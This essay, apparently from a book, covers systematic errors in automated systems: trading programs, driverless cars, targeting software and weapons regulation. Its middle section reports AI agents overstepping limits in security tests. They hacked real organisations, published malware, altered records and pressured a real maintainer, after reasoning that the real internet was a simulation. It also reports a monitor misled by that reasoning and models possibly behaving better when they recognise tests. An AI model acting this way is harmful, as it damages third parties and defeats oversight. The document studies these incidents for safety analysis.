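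On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulate the country's securities and futures markets, published a joint report that September. It centres on a program that an investment firm used to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the market.

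The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High volume is often a reasonable sign of liquidity, meaning that the market can absorb a large sale without the price moving much.

Trading volume was a misleading sign that afternoon. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long. They soon began selling what they had bought, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. It sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas a similar sale earlier that year, which took account of price and time as well as volume, had needed more than five hours to sell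 its first 75,000.

The program misread its surroundings and was also part of a feedback loop, because its own sales added to the volume that set its speed. In a simplified model, let B be the volume that would occur anyway, and let each contract the program sells generate k contracts of trading as buyers pass it on. Then

next minute's volume = B + 0.09 × k × last minute's volume

which has the same form as the equation for the video forecasts, with e = 0.09k. If k is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times B. It runs away only if k exceeds about 11.

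At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and prices began to rise.

The cause remains in dispute. CME Group, which owns the exchange, replied to the regulators that the firm's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while the program was running, and that the firm sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. A small share of volume does not rule out a feedback loop, because a loop depends on how much further trading each sale sets off. But if the program could sell 40,000 contracts during a recovery, its selling alone cannot explain the collapse, and the number of willing buyers must also have mattered.

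*The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined individual trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell, which suggests that their ordinary behaviour was enough to pass the selling pressure along. In 2015 American authorities charged the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, to create a false impression of selling. He pleaded guilty the following year, but his orders, too, were one of several influences on a market that was already falling.

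UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) explains why such causes are hard to separate. In a tightly coupled system, one component's behaviour directly affects the next with no slack, and complex connections can hide a feedback loop from the people in charge, who can only infer that it exists, sometimes after it has done its damage. The paper presents a "flash war", in which weapons interact as the trading programs did, as a possible cause of failure and not as something that has happened.

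### Written rules and learned models

The Patriot's classifier and the selling program both followed rules that people had written. Investigators can identify the rule that went wrong in such a system and work out when it will go wrong again. For example, any friendly aircraft that descended toward a Patriot on the same profile without a working transponder risked being misclassified in the same way. A programmer can change the rule and check what else the change affects.

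Learned models are harder for investigators to examine, as the pneumonia project found with its neural networks. Exponent could report which path Cruise's network had predicted for the pedestrian, but the network has no readable rule for investigators to check against other scenes.

Old accidents with rule-based systems are still useful evidence about what happens after a system has interpreted its inputs. A system that discards past observations, ignores how rare a threat is, or reacts to its own influence on a market will make errors whether a person wrote its classifier or a computer learned it. Many systems also combine learned models with written rules. In the Cruise car, a learned model predicted movement, while written rules chose the response to a collision, and the dragging resulted from the rules. The older cases cannot provide an error rate for learned systems or a list of the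 inputs that would mislead them.

Cummings looks at driverless cars because most AI in weapons today still follows written rules and armed forces rarely publish how it performs, whereas companies have to report crashes on public roads. She argues that testing weapons only in simulation would miss failures like those in the two largest categories in her table. The comparison has limits, since a car drives on mapped streets among people who mostly want to avoid a collision, while a weapon may face an enemy trying to deceive it.

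### Only the disasters

Inquiries begin after harm occurs, so the errors they cover are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a fleet of cars seriously misreads 1,000 scenes in a year, and a backup such as an alert operator or an emergency brake prevents a crash in 990 of them. Investigators of the other ten will find that the backup failed every time, although it worked in 99% of cases. Nobody could use the ten crashes alone to estimate how often the software misreads a scene.

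The same selection makes accidents look like improbable chains of events. The dragging in San Francisco required both a misread impact and a mislabelled map. Each error may have occurred separately on other trips without anyone noticing, because neither alone would have hurt anybody. The Phoenix recall is unusual because it followed two minor collisions without injuries.

Errors that do a little harm to many people, such as a risk score that is five points too high for thousands of patients, seldom lead to an inquiry because they cause no visible damage. When inquiries do take place, their findings do not always reach the people who could use them. Commercial airlines solved many early problems with automated cockpits by sharing accident reports in the 1990s, but Cummings finds that competition keeps driverless car companies from sharing what they learn from their crashes.

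## Investigations of AI agents that treated the real internet as a simulation

In 2026 Anthropic published detailed investigations of accidents involving its own Claude models. An AI agent's transcript records what the model observed and did, as a driverless car's log does, but it also includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Investigators can therefore read how the model described its situation at each step, although this reasoning may not be what drives the model's actions.

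In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth case, from January. It searched about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious, and published a fuller analysis in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

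All four incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company called Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the exercises had left a connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models had permission to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with released products.

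| Model | What led it to real systems | How it described them | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to publish a malicious software package for the fictional target to install | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours, so it searched nearby addresses | A replica of the internet, with targets meant for other contestants | It recognised a real company and stopped |
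| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | A real company that was part of the exercise | In the most closely studied run, it lost access |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and could not abort the task | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its budget of text |

Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's package in the hour or so before the public repository removed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that were checking new packages for malware. One system leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded and altered real users' records.

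### Clues that Mythos 5 explained away

At action 81 of about 1,880, Mythos 5 noted that the repository's defence against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. It cited website security certificates from authorities it did not recognise and computer clocks that showed a date in 2026. The certificates and the date were genuine. A model's training text ends some time before its release, so the correct date can look like one in the future. When security scanners later installed the package, Mythos 5 mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

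To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise these clues, Anthropic showed each result from the run to separate copies of the model, without context, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probably real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It had described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and had not said whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

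This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself. The copies also had not read the prompt's false assurance that there was no internet access. That assurance gave the original model a legitimate reason to discount any single clue, but under Bayes' rule the discount should have shrunk as independent clues accumulated. A complete replica of the internet could have explained all the clues, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in one.

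Anthropic next tested whether the model's interpretation of its situation affected its behaviour. It restarted the run from selected points with edited evidence, a method called resampling. At action 67, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, adding stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the permitted environment in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. At an earlier point, action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of replays, whatever the evidence.

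If belief in a simulation made the attack acceptable to the model, such a large change in its statements should have reduced the attacks. But many of those statements were only hedges, and a model that says a target might be real may still rate a simulation as more likely. Anthropic therefore also added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

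Mythos 5's interpretation of its environment affected its actions only once the evidence left no room for a simulation. When the model conceded some chance of real harm, often about 10%, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the concession and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

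### A feedback loop within a single run

An agent rereads its prompt, the results of its actions and what it has written so far before each step, so a feedback loop can form within a single run, as in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Vaid. Once Mythos 5 had written that it was in a simulation, it read each new clue alongside that statement and a growing record of actions that would be acceptable only in a simulation.

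Anthropic measured the effect of the model's recent turns by adding a user message to the transcript and replaying the run from points near harmful actions. The message reminded the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Last item in the transcript | 90% |
| Followed by one of the model's own turns | 55% |
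| Followed by two | 45% |
| Followed by three | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Most of the loss came with the first turn. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined closely. The model's own activity may not be the only cause. A reminder could also lose force just because it is further back in the text, and the test does not separate these two causes. Even so, three turns are very few in a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

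Mythos 5's answers to questions changed in a similar way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this peaked at about 88% soon after the model settled on the upload. It fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though the model had by then seen far more evidence that the internet was real.

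The answers also shifted after compaction, in which the software periodically replaces earlier text in the transcript with a summary because long runs exceed what a model can read at once. After the first compaction, acknowledgements of possible harm fell from between 5% and 25% to almost none. After the second, they jumped to about 40%, then settled near 30%. The internet had not changed at either point, which suggests that the model's stated view depended heavily on how the transcript described the situation.

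### A faulty test or a biased model

Anthropic's July report described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model does not behave as its developers intend. On this view, the models were arguably reasonable to treat what they found as simulated, since Anthropic had told them there was no internet access. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) similarly says that the models had not escaped from their environment, because it was already connected to the internet.

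The September report withdrew much of this. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions, and recklessness, or continuing a task even when this could cause harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still identified the supply of outside tests as the main problem. It argued that Mythos 5 had followed its instructions while acting on a false premise, which the model defended against contrary evidence.

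Both explanations can be true. A sealed environment would have prevented the incident, but the open connection does not explain why Mythos 5 dismissed the evidence it had. An incident in Britain suggests that the false prompt was not essential. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs and that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access.

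In the worst of these runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI was at first unsure to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

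Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the run in a simulator, using a summary of the model's earlier work. Compaction had carried the misreading into the original summary, which referred to real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", so the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued or prepared the attack in every run. When the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

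### Honest misreading or motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depended partly on whether they would let it finish the task, and not only on the evidence. If the model had simply misread the evidence, its errors should fall both for and against continuing the task, and its answer should be the same regardless of the audience.

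Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the only route it had found must be the intended one. This assumes that the situation was an exercise, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the maintainer really was a person, and a model that reached that conclusion had sound arguments available and less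 need for invalid ones.

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic considers this effect small and found that the wording of questions generally influenced the answers.

Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model had not written down, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real. But the tool can invent things, and Anthropic regards this evidence as weak. When the translation describes the model as "building a justification for continuing", it may only be summarising the model's text, which is an argument for continuing. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly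 aware of being misleading.

Momentum could produce many of the same errors even if the agent had no bias toward finishing the task. In the Mythos 5 run, the conclusion "this is a simulation" was already in the transcript and also allowed the attack to proceed, so most of the tests cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The internal research model is a better comparison because it considered at length whether it was in a simulation before attacking anything. It classified 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence without context classified 66% as real. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model decided that it was in a simulation in 75% of replays. Anthropic then kept the evidence the same but told the model it could abandon a broken task without penalty. In replays that started when the original target disappeared, the model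 quit within four turns every time. When it was told this while deliberating about the internet, it quit within ten turns in 40% of replays. This suggests that the lack of a way out contributed to the attack, although the test measured whether the model quit, not how it interpreted the evidence.

The same model had been the main source of optimism in July, because it was the newest of the three and had stopped after recognising a real company. The replays made this look more like luck, because from the same point the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

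Recklessness is the better supported of the two faults that Anthropic named. Mythos 5 continued even when it wrote that its target might be real, which supports the charge whether or not its statements were sincere. The model clearly interpreted evidence in favour of continuing, but the experiments don't show how much of that bias came from its goal and how much from its own earlier text. Anthropic cautions that restarted runs may exaggerate the behaviour, because the model inherits a transcript that already contains harmful steps. Anthropic also used other AI models to classify most of the results, so it trusts differences between conditions more than the exact percentages.

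Biased reasoning can also mislead a second system. Anthropic tested a monitoring program that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The program flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions, their results and the user's messages, the program flagged about 50%.

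### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 usually identified the company as real rather than simulated. When Anthropic interrupted the run and asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. But 75% of the time it also said that it had permission to access the company's system, because it could reach the system from the exercise network and the company shared a name with the fictional target. It often guessed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers.

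Anthropic replayed the attack with different additions to the transcript.

| Addition | Only read pages or data | Tried to alter data, bypass controls or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

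More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference because Opus 4.7 already accepted this, but evidence about permission made a large difference. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. But it raised the question of ownership or permission on its own in only 1.5% of replays. Like Mythos 5, it could answer a direct question correctly and still act on the wrong answer.

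The July report suggested that a prompt clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. That fix suits Opus 4.7's mistake well, but it looks less reliable for Mythos 5, which often ignored a reminder after a few turns of its own activity.

The early version of Opus 4.6 made a mistake closer to Opus 4.7's. It never called its environment simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages treated the outside machines as part of the exercise. Anthropic is less concerned about this case, largely because the model tried to abandon the task when its target became unreachable, and seven more times after that. A fault in the harness prevented it from quitting.

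### Training inside simulations

Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but the training data contained a possible precedent. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes involved practice websites whose faults made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was "a sandbox anyway".

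The websites in these episodes were simulated, so the model had read its situation correctly. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may incline models to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. That would be transfer context bias, since the assumption was accurate in training but not in the incidents on the real internet. The inference that harmful acts are acceptable in a simulation was wrong in both settings, but it had much worse consequences in the real incidents. Anthropic's explanation remains a hypothesis. The behaviour became less common as Mythos 5's training continued, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently.

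Anthropic probably made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out a few training exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It trained one version with the exercises and one without, and released the second because employees found it more usable. It later continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy's average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released model scored about 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake.

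### Newer models and milder cases

Anthropic and AISI both built simulated exercises to test whether other models would behave the same way. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two later models. Järviniemi and colleagues counted only attempts to deliver malicious code to a party outside the task, and found rates of 60% for Mythos 5, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attempts in 32% of runs, so the problem is not confined to Claude.

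The later Claude models may have improved less than these figures suggest, because they might be behaving well because they recognise the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that these models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. By contrast, in every harmful run of Anthropic's simulated exercise, the model correctly described at least part of the environment as fake, so it may have caused harm because it recognised the simulation. Neither set of results can establish what the newer models would do on the real internet.

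Milder cases have occurred on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form it should not have submitted, and working around a token or fee that restricted access to data. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the earlier incidents. Because the categories describe Claude's actions rather than what it believed the websites were, the cases fit the pattern of recklessness more clearly than that of misreading.

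Much of the evidence on the four original incidents comes from Anthropic, which made the models. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation of at least eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff. METR's October 20 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, is separate from that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report and call their review relatively lightweight, so it is not an independent check on the experiments with Mythos 5.

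## Why systematic errors look unpredictable in operation

In hindsight, many of these errors have simple causes, such as the rule that made the Tempe test car discard an object's history, yet the people who ran these systems did not foresee the errors. This can happen because a system can be technically predictable without being operationally predictable. It is technically predictable if it performs in use as it did in tests, and operationally predictable if its users can foresee what it will do in a particular setting.

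The booksellers' programs were technically fully predictable. Anyone who knew bordeebook's price could have calculated profnath's next price to the cent, but neither seller foresaw that the price of a book about flies would reach $23 million.

Both meanings matter in two UNIDIR reports by Arthur Holland Michel. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) examines what it means for military AI to be predictable and understandable. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, summarise one of its conclusions, that predictability depends on the surroundings and on how well operators can understand the system, as well as on the system itself. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) warns that autonomous systems may perform worse in war than in tests, and that some of their failures will be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

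An error with a regular cause can be predicted, at least once someone has seen it happen. Before December 11, 2023, perhaps nobody could have foreseen that a Waymo car would hit a pickup truck being towed backwards at an angle, but anyone who knew about the first collision that day could have foreseen the second.

An error with a regular cause can surprise operators for at least three reasons. The outcome may depend on a history that nobody recorded, a rare combination of ordinary conditions may trigger the error, or the operators may misunderstand what the output means.

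### A history that nobody recorded

Two copies of a program can respond differently to the same input if they received different inputs earlier. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives the example of programs that update a probability with each new piece of evidence. Repeating an input can increase its weight.

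A program might start with a 1% probability of an attack and treat a radar report as five times more likely during an attack than otherwise. One report raises the probability to 4.8%. If a faulty link delivers the same report three times, and the program counts each copy as new evidence, the probability reaches 56%. With the alarm set at 50%, this program sounds the alarm, while an identical program that received the report once stays silent, although both operators see the same report on their screens.

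Engineers sometimes add this dependence on the past deliberately. Larwood and colleagues describe a light that is green when a reading is above 50% and red otherwise. Small fluctuations around 50% make it flicker. A common fix, called hysteresis, is to use two thresholds, for instance turning the light green above 55% and red below 45%. This stops the flicker, but at a reading of 50% the light is green if the reading has fallen from above 55% and red if it has risen from below 45%. An operator who has just come on shift cannot tell from the reading which colour to expect.

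Feedback loops also make systematic errors look unpredictable, but over months or years. In the urn model, early chance discoveries of crime can determine how patrols are divided between two equally dangerous areas. Two police forces with identical software could therefore end up with opposite patrol maps, and neither could explain its map from the code.

Bode and Bhila raise a similar concern about military decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend actions to commanders. A system that repeatedly flags people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood may come to treat everyone who fits that description as a threat. They argue that such a system becomes "fundamentally hard to predict" if it also keeps learning from its users. They describe this as a risk and report no measured case.

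A complete log would remove much of this uncertainty. Anthropic could replay Mythos 5's attack from chosen points because the transcript preserved the history. Some uncertainty would remain because language models usually generate text partly at random. Replays from the same point therefore ended differently, and Anthropic could estimate only how often each outcome occurred.

### Ordinary conditions in a rare combination

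Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about *Known Unknowns*, gives the example of an infrared sensor that might mistake an ordinary cluster of hot radiators for a group of people. Soldiers would know to watch for an error that tests had revealed, such as a targeting camera confusing trees with civilians. But if no test had included the radiators, they would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

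Tests cannot cover every combination of conditions. Twenty conditions, each present or absent, such as fog, a low sun or a wet road, can combine in more than a million ways. If each is present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, any particular four will coincide in only one scene in 10,000. But there are 4,845 possible sets of four, and about 13% of scenes contain at least four of the conditions. Operators therefore see unusual combinations regularly. Nearly all of these may be harmless, and operators have nothing to distinguish them from the few that are not.

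Scharre (2016) draws the same conclusion about weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, arguing that as systems become more complex, the possible interactions within them and with their surroundings become too numerous to verify. Spazian and colleagues add that hidden interactions between systems can create feedback loops, perhaps more often when the systems rely on machine learning.

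The mistakes of learned models are usually not random, so experience with other machines is a poor guide to what an operator will see. As Carnegie Mellon University's *Planning for Mistakes* points out, people usually treat physical failures, such as a broken steel axle, as random events whose probability they can estimate.

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 machines that each fail, on average, one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, the operator sees about one failure a day and soon knows what to expect. If they instead share a fault that appears only in a kind of weather that covers the whole region one day in 1,000, the average failure rate is the same, but the operator typically sees no failures for months or years and then 1,000 in one day.

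Weapons are especially exposed to systematic errors. Corvinak's *Lethal autonomy machine learning operation and predictability can we truly control it* (2025) notes that mass-produced weapons have almost identical hardware and software, so one error can affect all of them. Scharre warns that large numbers of these weapons could fail at once and attack their own side.

### A wrong idea of what the output means

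A commander who misunderstands how a weapon sorts ships will find its choices erratic, but someone who knows the rule could predict every one.

Grimm and Hartzog build a legal argument on cases like this. Negligence law has trouble with automated systems because courts hesitate to blame people for system behaviour they could not reasonably have anticipated. Grimm and Hartzog argue that the most important failures behind unpredictable harm are in communication, clarity and education. If they are right, some of the unpredictability is avoidable, since a developer who knows what an output means can explain it to its users.

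An explanation helps less when users understand the output but cannot tell that it is wrong. Holland Michel gave Popular Science the hypothetical example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. The soldiers who act on the rating know what it means but may have no time to check it.

Operators also adapt to a confusing system, which can make the results even harder to predict. Larwood and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that recommends landing orders to air traffic controllers. If its recommendations keep changing or take too long to understand, some controllers may start to ignore them and others may accept them without understanding them. The landing order then depends partly on the habits of whoever is on duty, which testing the program alone would not measure.

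### The Air Force targeting test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program in which both the setting and the output were misleading. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, the program performed well in perfect conditions, with data from a sensor viewing one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was then accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

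The 90% in the headline is the program's confidence, which stayed high while its answers were mostly wrong, not an earlier accuracy that later fell. The article gives no measured accuracy for the first sensor. Simpson was describing a test when he gave the 25% figure, though Military Times later called it the result in "real conditions". An operator who trusted the program's confidence would have expected 10 errors in every 100 detections but gotten about 75.

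The cause was distribution shift, not a feedback loop. The program's answers did not move the sensor or put more missiles in front of it, so the new images would have looked the same without the program. In a feedback loop, the program's output changes the data it later receives. The two problems also need different repairs. Correctly labelled images from the new sensor would supply what the training data lacked, whereas a police department that retrains on the results of its own patrols may strengthen the original error.

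The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test cannot show which of them mattered most. Simpson blamed the Air Force for supplying the wrong training data. But if the program was meant only for the first sensor, its training data may have been clean, and the mistake was to use the program with the second sensor.

Car companies can fix a gap like this by collecting more pictures. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and they can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles. Researchers increasingly generate artificial images instead.

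### What 3,000 failure-free tests can establish

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has just under a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests, and a system that fails more often has an even lower chance. So 3,000 tests without a failure support, with 95% confidence, an upper bound of about one failure in 1,000 uses. More generally, the upper bound at this confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

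| Failure-free trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the second bound from about 3,000 to about 4,700. The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A system that passes 3,000 trials may be flawless, or it may fail once in 1,000 uses, which would mean 50 failures a day for a system that makes 50,000 decisions daily.

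All of this holds only if use resembles the tests and deployment does not change the setting. Rare combinations and distribution shift break the first condition. If a system always fails in one combination of conditions, and that combination occurs in one test scene in 100,000, there is a 97% chance that 3,000 trials never include it. If the system is then deployed in a region where the combination occurs in one scene in 50, it will fail 2% of the time, or 20 times the bound. Near-duplicates also weaken the bound. If 3,000 test images come from 30 flights, and the images from each flight are almost identical, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, which support a bound of only about one in ten.

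Misreading also breaks the first condition, that tests resemble use. A system that relies on a misleading cue will pass every test in which the cue still works. If an AI agent behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the tests it recognises do not resemble use, however many there are.

When people misinterpret a program's output, the error bound still holds, but it applies to a different question from the one they are asking. For example, 3,000 correct predictions of arrests don't show how well a program predicts crimes, because nobody counted its errors in predicting crimes.

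Feedback loops break the second condition. The booksellers' programs would have passed 3,000 one-day trials, because the absurd price took weeks to build up. Each trial of a loop must therefore cover a whole history, not a single decision. Showing that fewer than one deployment in 1,000 runs away within a year would take about 3,000 separate year-long deployments, each with its own records. A simulation can supply that many, but only by assuming how strong the feedback is. Retraining adds another difficulty, because trials of the old model put no firm bound on the new model's failure rate.

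### Predictability in the rules on weapons

Governments have been debating how much unpredictability to allow in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit may be unable to comply.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, quotes the proposal, which would ban weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The ban would apply to how a force uses a weapon as well as to its design, so it covers operational unpredictability. The same weapon might therefore be acceptable on the open sea but forbidden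 in a city.

Blanchard and colleagues reply that such a ban would be hard to apply, because predictability is a spectrum and every realistic weapon lies between the extremes. They would assess predictability alongside other factors, such as warhead size, distance to civilians and the means of switching the weapon off. A highly unpredictable system with negligible effects might then be acceptable. The ICRC's word "sufficiently" also implies that predictability is a matter of degree, so the dispute is partly about where to draw the line and who should draw it.

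Another reply is that a system can be reliable on average even if its individual errors are unpredictable. Gunners cannot say exactly where one shell will land, but armies use artillery because they know how widely the shells scatter. Likewise, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although their makers did not foresee every error. A weapon that hit fewer civilians than human soldiers hit would save lives even if nobody could predict its mistakes.

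This argument is weakest for systematic errors. Weapons with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day, like the machines with the shared fault, whereas shells scatter largely independently. A good average is also measured in particular settings, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create different ones.

Limits on use are a better answer, because they work even when nobody can foresee the error. Scharre measures the danger by the damage a weapon could do before an operator can correct the error. Suppose a faulty weapon carries 20 missiles and fires one a minute. If an operator needs five minutes to notice and stop it, the weapon can make about five wrong attacks. If nobody can intervene, it can make 20, and 50 weapons with the same fault can make 1,000. Smaller magazines, shorter missions and closer supervision all reduce these numbers. Restricting a weapon to familiar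 settings also keeps its operating conditions closer to those in its tests, which makes a bound on its failure rate more believable.

Scharre thinks the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled contexts. Spazian and colleagues likewise judged that constrained autonomy in specific tasks could be lawful, but that a system performing every step of a mission alone probably could not be. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* reports that speakers at United Nations meetings gave examples of autonomous systems that could comply with the law without endangering civilians indiscriminately.

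CCW GGE (2019), a working paper submitted to the United Nations' expert group on these weapons, is more cautious. It says that every autonomous weapon will always be somewhat unpredictable because it interacts with its environment, and that limits on task, time and area may reduce this only "to some extent". It describes human supervision and the ability to switch a weapon off as minimum requirements, but "no panacea". The Patriot crew in 2003, for example, had final authority over whether to fire and still fired on a friendly aircraft.

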